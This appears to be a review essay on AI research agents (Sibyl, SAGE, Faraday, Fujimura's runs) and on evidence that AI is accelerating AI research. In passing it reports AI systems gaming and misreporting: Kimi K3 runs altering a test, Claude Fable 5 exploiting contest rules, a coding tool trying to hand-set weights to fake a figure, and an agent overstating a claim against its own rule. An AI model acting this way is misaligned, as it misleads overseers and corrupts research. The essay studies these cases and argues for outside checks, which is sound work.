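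In a project on sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find recognisable features inside a neural network, a lesson Sibyl had recorded did change its work, but only after the system had repeatedly failed to act on it. Sibyl wrote in its notes nine times that a script should compare the numbers in the paper with the source data. By then the draft contained a figure of 12.3% where the data gave 0.0%. The check finally became compulsory. Once the script existed, 51 of its 53 comparisons passed, and the paper's headline effect shrank from 4.1-fold to 2.7-fold.

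Wang, Xie and colleagues found eight clear cases of a lesson changing later behaviour, usually within one round of work. They picked these by hand from the records of their own system, Sibyl, and did not estimate how many lessons had no effect. They also did not compare Sibyl with a version that keeps the same notes but does not route them to particular agents. They claim only that the mechanism can work, which the cases do show.

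### Diagnosing failed experiments

An agent that settles on the first explanation for a disappointing result may repair the wrong thing. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* introduced SAGE, a system that considers several explanations before it acts. If an experiment produced no measurements, SAGE repairs the code. Otherwise, a model proposes three to five explanations, each with evidence from the run, and a separate critic scores how serious each one is. A fixed rule then turns the top explanation into an action, from a small repair to a new hypothesis. SAGE also has a check that stops it from dropping a hypothesis just because a valid experiment found a small or negative effect.

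SAGE obtained real measurements on 11 of 12 topics. The same system with ordinary reflection, in which a model reads the logs and writes one critique, obtained them on five. Two of the simpler system's failures came from technical faults unrelated to diagnosis. Excluding those two topics, SAGE succeeded on nine of ten and the simpler system on five. The ablations, which Claude Opus 4.8 scored, also favor SAGE.

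| Version of SAGE | Range of paper scores, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 5–8 |
| No separate critic | 5–7 |
| Only one explanation | 3–7 |
| No diagnosis, only code repair | 0–6 |

The ranges are weak evidence because a single paper can set either end, and they do not quite match the main evaluation, where one paper by the complete system scored 4. Firmer support comes from three people with doctorates in machine learning, who read papers on six of the topics without knowing their source. They gave SAGE an average of 5.67 out of 10, compared with 4.72 for the template-free AI Scientist. But better diagnosis did not make the papers publishable. Under a strict conference-style review by an AI, papers from SAGE and the simpler system all scored between 2 and 3.

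Agents can also change direction too soon. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a supervisor agent whose only job is to hold other agents to their approved direction for at least 60 of the system's time steps. The supervisor is not allowed to suggest topics or changes to the code. Such a rule might have helped the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that kept switching hypotheses in the shadow evaluation until little money was left. It would not help an agent that keeps pursuing a bad idea, so a system also needs some way to tell whether a direction is still worth pursuing.

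### Asking better questions

All these repairs start from a question somebody has already chosen. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave an agent only the broad area of new technologies applied to problems in society, using open data. The agent, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, listed recent technologies, worked out what each made newly possible, and looked for people outside computer science who could now make a decision they couldn't before. It wrote at least 12 questions this way. It was told to discard any whose answer would change nobody's decision, and to revise or discard any whose answer followed from definitions or could not be checked against public data. GPT-6 Astra then criticised the top five without seeing how the agent had ranked them.

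All five runs went from a question to a revised paper without research advice from people. The critic made 119 points across the runs, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. In every run, the adopted points changed how the agent measured or compared things. In a study of crop diversity in Switzerland, for example, the critic objected to using the same map to calibrate and test a method, because both steps would share the map's errors. The agent switched to farmers' declarations, but an AI reviewer later found that these now served both purposes, so the switch had not fully removed the problem.

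The critic never changed which question the agent chose, partly because the instructions barred the agent from basing its choice on the critic's rankings or new topics. The critic could still have led the agent to drop a candidate question by exposing a flaw, but the result does not show that critics in general cannot improve the choice of question.

The questions were sensible but modest. Four of the five chosen studies used numerical summaries of a year's satellite images. Two outside AI reviewers gave the papers average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5, and rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's setup in 19 of their 20 reviews. No human experts have graded the papers yet. People also strongly influenced the questions by setting the research area. During development, after Fujimura replaced the assigned field, computer science, with one sentence suggesting problems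 in society, 14 of the next 15 candidate questions were about society.

### Putting false claims through an external gate

An external gate is a check outside the system that a result must pass before it counts. The gate can be a proof checker, data that the search never used, a laboratory assay or a person. Most of the 21 systems in the audit by Wang, Tian and colleagues had no such gate, but Robin's loop requires an assay before it treats a drug candidate as valid.

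Testing on held-out data is often the easiest check to add in machine learning. In the Agentic Scientist's mathematics task, the best program improved accuracy by about 19 percentage points on the data that guided the search. The best gain on test problems not used in the search was about 20 points, so the improvement was real. Retraining also showed that the best program from the two-worker runs sometimes failed to train properly, a problem that was not visible in the search scores.

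One of Fujimura's runs shows how a gate handles a less clear-cut question. The agent investigated whether adding satellite summaries to public data on terrain, surface water and drainage helps match wetlands with similar water conditions.

1. **Before the run,** the agent saved its plan under version control. The plan fixed the baseline and included controls in which the satellite summaries were shuffled, so that they carried no real information. It also contained a rule for when the agent would have to qualify its claim.
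2. **After the run,** Claude Opus 5.5 received a copy of the draft and all the records. It checked that the plan came before the results, reran the study and reproduced the numbers exactly. It also found that the shuffled summaries had changed the result as much as the real ones. The abstract presented the improvement as a finding anyway and ignored the agent's own rule.
3. **On failure,** the reviewer marked the problem as critical and the agent had two hours to respond. It withdrew the main claim and wrote that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

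Fixing the controls in advance makes the risk of a false claim predictable. If the real summaries carry no useful information, they are as likely as any of *k* shuffled versions to give the best result. The chance that they beat all of them is then

1 / (*k* + 1)

Under a rule that accepts the claim only if the real data rank first against 19 shuffled versions, a useless method will pass 5% of the time. That chance can be much higher if an agent picks its rule after seeing the results.

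Under this gate, the agent decided how to answer the review, and nobody reviewed the final version. The reviewer reran the agent's own code, so it could have missed errors in that code's logic. A stricter gate would hold back the paper until the reviewer had approved the revised claim, and would check the main result with a separately written program.

Claims are faster to check when records link them to evidence. The Agentic Scientist keeps a map from each claim to its source, and an agent that cannot change the files compares the two. Sibyl labels each claim by how well tested it is, and its writing agent is not allowed to turn a pilot result into a general conclusion. SAGE blanks out any number in a table that it cannot match to a measurement.

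Each kind of record has limits. SAGE checks tables but not prose, and one of its papers named a different dataset from the one the code had used. It also blanked 24 correct values because it misread the commas in large numbers. Tracing numbers to a log would not have exposed the Kimi K3 runs either, because their scores were real outputs of an altered test.

### Training models to choose better experiments

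Developers can also train the model itself to make better research decisions. Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the AI lab Inherent did this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). For each of their 310 tasks, they removed one figure from a published paper and asked an agent to recreate the result within an hour, using a seventh of a GPU. The original experiment is often too large for those limits, so the agent has to work out which parts are essential to the claim.

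The agent Faraday is a small open model that plans the work and hands the coding to a larger model. During training, it made eight attempts at each task. A judge based on GPT-5.5 inspected the code and the full record of each attempt. It scored how closely the figure matched, whether the experiment supported the paper's claim and tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it had cheated. The judge also estimated how much each step had contributed. Reinforcement learning then made the choices in the better attempts more likely.

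Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a small model, on machine-learning papers and tested it on 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before training, the same model did worst of all, even with the same coding tool. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds did not help much, so the training seems to explain the gain.

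The individual runs suggest that Faraday learned more than how to present results. In one task, a neural network had to learn to produce a regular rhythm, and training failed at first. Faraday's coding tool tried to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing anything. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

The judge is the weak point because, based on its rankings, it would put two attempts in the same order as a human expert only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two experts would agree about 65% of the time, and two runs of the judge 83%. The tasks behind these figures were chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed on them, so agreement may be higher on other tasks. Still, even a consistent judge can reward something that experts do not value. Experts did prefer Faraday to both rivals in 29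 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had chosen cases in which the judge already rated Faraday much higher.

Replication tasks also supply the question and the claim to be tested. To get closer to original research, the team had Claude invent 20 variations with a new dataset or a different claim, and the judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. No human has checked the judge's verdicts on such tasks, so it is still unclear whether Faraday has learned taste that extends to new questions.

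### Keeping a scientist at the wheel

People steered the research behind Sakana AI's conference acceptance. They used a development version of the Agentic Scientist to study ways of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change. They chose the topic and benchmarks and wrote the first rubrics, one of which barred the agent from using backpropagation in a hidden form. The agent proposed and tested methods. ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted the paper as a talk after one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject.

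Before submission, people added text equal to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7%. They removed citations that did not support the claims next to them, and changed a statement that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that the two were on par. The system's own checks had missed these errors. Sakana AI submitted only this paper and steered the project, so the acceptance is evidence about a team of people and AI and does not show how much each contributed.

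Scientists also know things that are not in the data. The nonprofit research institute Ai2 worked with cancer researchers on AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for surprising patterns. According to Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers contributed their expertise. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder of Ai2 argues that scientists need to be able to change an agent's instructions, data and tools mid-project, and that current agents make this hard. This evidence comes from the experience of a developer and its partners rather than from a controlled test.

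Designs differ in how much of a scientist's time they use. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) lets scientists supply their own hypotheses and collections of papers, while a director agent passes findings between specialised tools. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) replaces live advice with a stored profile of a researcher's taste, which the system consults at four points where it must choose a direction. Its ablation removes the profile, but the remaining instructions already contain the core of the researcher's preferences, so the comparison can measure only what the profile adds to them.

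### Full autonomy or outside control?

The main argument for full autonomy is that it would let discoveries accumulate quickly. Jeff Clune, one of the makers of The AI Scientist, told UBC Computer Science that future systems could form communities of AI agents, with each discovery building on earlier ones in an endless process. If a person had to approve each step, such a community could work only as fast as people can read. Lange and colleagues add that autonomous runs can cheaply screen many directions, leaving people to develop the best. Fujimura argues that the best way to study an AI scientist is to leave it alone and publish every run, because when people choose the question and select the results, nobody can see what the AI would have chosen.

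The case for outside control is that a system cannot reliably detect what its own rules leave out. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that newer systems for self-correction almost always rely on an external signal, such as the result of running the code or the output of a solver. They call this a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability. In a community of agents, others would have built on the inflated scores from the Kimi K3 runs, because those scores had passed every automatic check.

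Agents under outside control can still plan and run experiments without asking permission. The main disagreement is over whether a check can be independent without involving a person. A proof checker can provide such a check, and so can an assay if the claim is narrow enough. No comparable instrument can test whether a baseline is fair or a question is worth asking, and AI reviewers tend to make the same errors as one another.

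People could audit a random sample of accepted results instead of inspecting them all. If one accepted result in ten breaks a rule that nobody thought to write down, an audit of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one such case. People can then add the rule and recheck the rest. If the fault affects only one result in 200, the same audit has about a 10% chance of finding it, so detecting rare faults would still require independent replication.

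For now, the evidence favours autonomous execution under outside control, because people or separately run checks caught the most serious faults in these studies. The evidence is not conclusive, since no study ran the same questions both with and without outside control.

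## Would more capable models be enough?

Researchers disagree about whether better models alone will close the remaining gap. Optimists point out that AI already helps the people who build it, and that forecasters have tended to underestimate its progress. Sceptics reply that AI helps most on tasks with a clear score, and that open-ended research may not improve at the same rate. The two sides often defend different claims. AI can speed up researchers even if it can't carry out a whole project, and when it can, the results may still need checking.

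### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that models are improving faster comes from inside Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff studied the company's benchmark scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment for the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

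The public part of the evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
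| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the METR team was not unanimous. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it is.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said the biggest of these was probably hiring. There was no control group, and outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October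 2026* (2026), is that the information could help other developers accelerate.

Many forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Such misses are a good reason to distrust predictions that a measured trend is about to stop, but a weaker reason to distrust predictions about abilities that nobody measures well. In the shadow evaluations, most collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering but correctly expected weak creativity and judgement to limit them.

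### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. In March, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Brinsa reports that by October the average answer in informal staff polls was 12 times.

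These figures probably exaggerate the gain. Anthropic calls the code count "almost certainly an overstatement" of productivity and expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. People can also mistake a slowdown for a speed-up. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

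Even a correct estimate of how much AI speeds up work can mislead about the value gained, because people may use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work was.

OpenAI gives a similar account in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every human working day. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

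### Working through Amdahl's law

Making researchers faster does not necessarily speed up progress by the same factor, because the work that stays slow limits the total gain (Amdahl's law). Suppose the work that takes up 80% of research time becomes 100 times faster. The whole then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, so it is about 4.8 times as fast. Making the automated part 1,000 times faster would raise this only to 4.98. Almost all the remaining time is spent on the work that was not sped up, so further gains have to come from there.

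| What happens to the other 20% | Share of the original time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.208 | 4.8 times |
| It takes half as long | 0.108 | 9.3 times |
| It becomes ten times faster | 0.028 | 36 times |
| It also becomes 100 times faster | 0.010 | 100 times |

The table explains much of the disagreement. Someone who expects research judgement to stay with people will predict a roughly fivefold gain and then a plateau. Someone who expects AI to handle half of that judgement will predict nearly twice that gain, and each further increase in AI's share adds more than the last.

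Working in parallel helps in a more limited way. A researcher can make the decisions for the next project while agents carry out the current one, but must still spend 20% of the original project time on each. One researcher can therefore complete at most five projects in the time that one used to take. If four people or agents can share the decisions equally, a single project becomes about 17 times as fast (1/0.058). But they cannot share decisions that depend on one another, such as when the result of one experiment determines the next.

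Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's figures contradict this. Suppose its researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. The amount of code rose eightfold, so the researchers must have changed their mix of work, for instance by running experiments they would once have skipped. One researcher told METR that they now run such experiments, which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement.

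Kwa uses a standard economic formula in which code can partly replace other work:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The true figure may be lower, because AI may write more lines for the same function or produce code that hardly matters. Kwa estimates about 2.5, but colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

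### Will the acceleration compound?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

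Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI boosts only labour, labour has to become 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra's estimate, which allows for uncertainty, is four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten times by now, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Kwa's guess is lower, at about 3.5 times, because it uses a formula that does not separate better algorithms from more training compute.

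By Cotra's figures, researchers who are ten times as productive make progress only twice as fast, because bottlenecks already absorb most of the benefit. Cotra is still alarmed because the gain could compound, with better models speeding up researchers, who then build the next models sooner. A naive extrapolation of this trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

Whether that happens depends on what obstacles arise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the sceptical view and respond that people often fail to recognise a bottleneck until it blocks them. For example, companies realised how much energy infrastructure mattered only once they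 were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This is a fair warning about any one-year forecast, but it gives no way to predict when the next obstacle will appear or how long it will last.

### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect fast progress wherever a program can check the result, such as in making existing AI systems cheaper and faster to run. They do not expect this to lead to broad self-improvement, in which AI takes over designing better AI. METR's finding is compatible with their view because it concerns well-specified tasks. Anthropic's results on a test it repeats with every new model are also compatible, because the goal and the measure are fixed in advance. In the test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times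 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times.

One of Anthropic's two answers is that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, so research would accelerate even if Claude never developed good taste. Narayanan and Kapoor could point to reasoning models as a counterexample. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models, which were a new kind of model. Nobody knows whether agents working towards fixed targets would have arrived at them.

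Anthropic's other answer is that models' research judgement is improving too. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. Claude models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

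Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had room to do better. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it would choose better than the researcher more than half the time only if more than about two thirds of all decisions were the kind that lead to a detour (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). The test is good evidence that Claude's judgement is improving and that it could give a useful second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but it does not show that Claude should make the decisions.

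Researchers at OpenAI describe a similar change. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) covers the company's November report, in which interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

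### Can AI do whole projects?

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

These tasks are only parts of projects. If a project needed five of the shorter tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish it without help about 2% of the time. Human steering helps a great deal. In the six months before September's report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

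At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

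The automated weak-to-strong researcher is Anthropic's best example of a complete project. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak and the strong model in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents had fully met their target, but it was a poor guide to whether the method would work in practice.

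### A better model or a better system?

There is good evidence that the model matters more than the harness, the software around it. Newer models made fewer false claims in *Into the Unknown* and raised The AI Scientist's review scores, while switching between two simple harnesses made little difference in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues.

A more capable model need not be larger, however. Training on replication tasks enabled Faraday, a small model, to beat two much stronger models at them. Better training, rather than greater size, may also give agents some of the habits they lack, such as abandoning a failed approach or budgeting their time. A system's design can also make up for its model's weaknesses, as SAGE's did by considering several explanations for a failed experiment.

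Other problems would remain even with a much better model. In the image-classifier contest, Claude Fable 5 was the best both at the task and at exploiting its rules, so greater skill did not make it adhere more closely to the test's purpose. More accurate models also tend to share a larger part of their errors, which makes them less useful for checking one another. Experiments would also still take time, since yeast grows at the same rate however capable the scientist is.

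The best argument that more capable models would be enough is that a sufficiently capable system would arrange its own outside checks, such as writing a formal proof, setting data aside before starting or ordering an assay. Current systems already do some of this, and better ones will probably do it more often and more wisely. But a system that designs its own check can build its own misunderstanding into it, as Fable 5 did with the checker that found 41 of 41 runs. It can also ignore the result unless something outside the system enforces it.

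### Can AI research do without outside checks?

Neither company runs its research this way. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but describes it as working under human supervision, and people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up a system. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, which creates a strong incentive to leave more of the checking to AI. The company estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a valuable extra check, but relying on it alone would have let the other two thirds through.

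Strong models still make errors that spread. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others the same day.

Better models will make a smaller share of false claims, but they will also make many more claims. Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 results a year, of which 10% are false. If a new model cuts that share to 2% but raises the number of results to 1,000, the laboratory will publish 20 false results a year instead of 10. The share would have to fall to 1% to keep the number of false results at 10.
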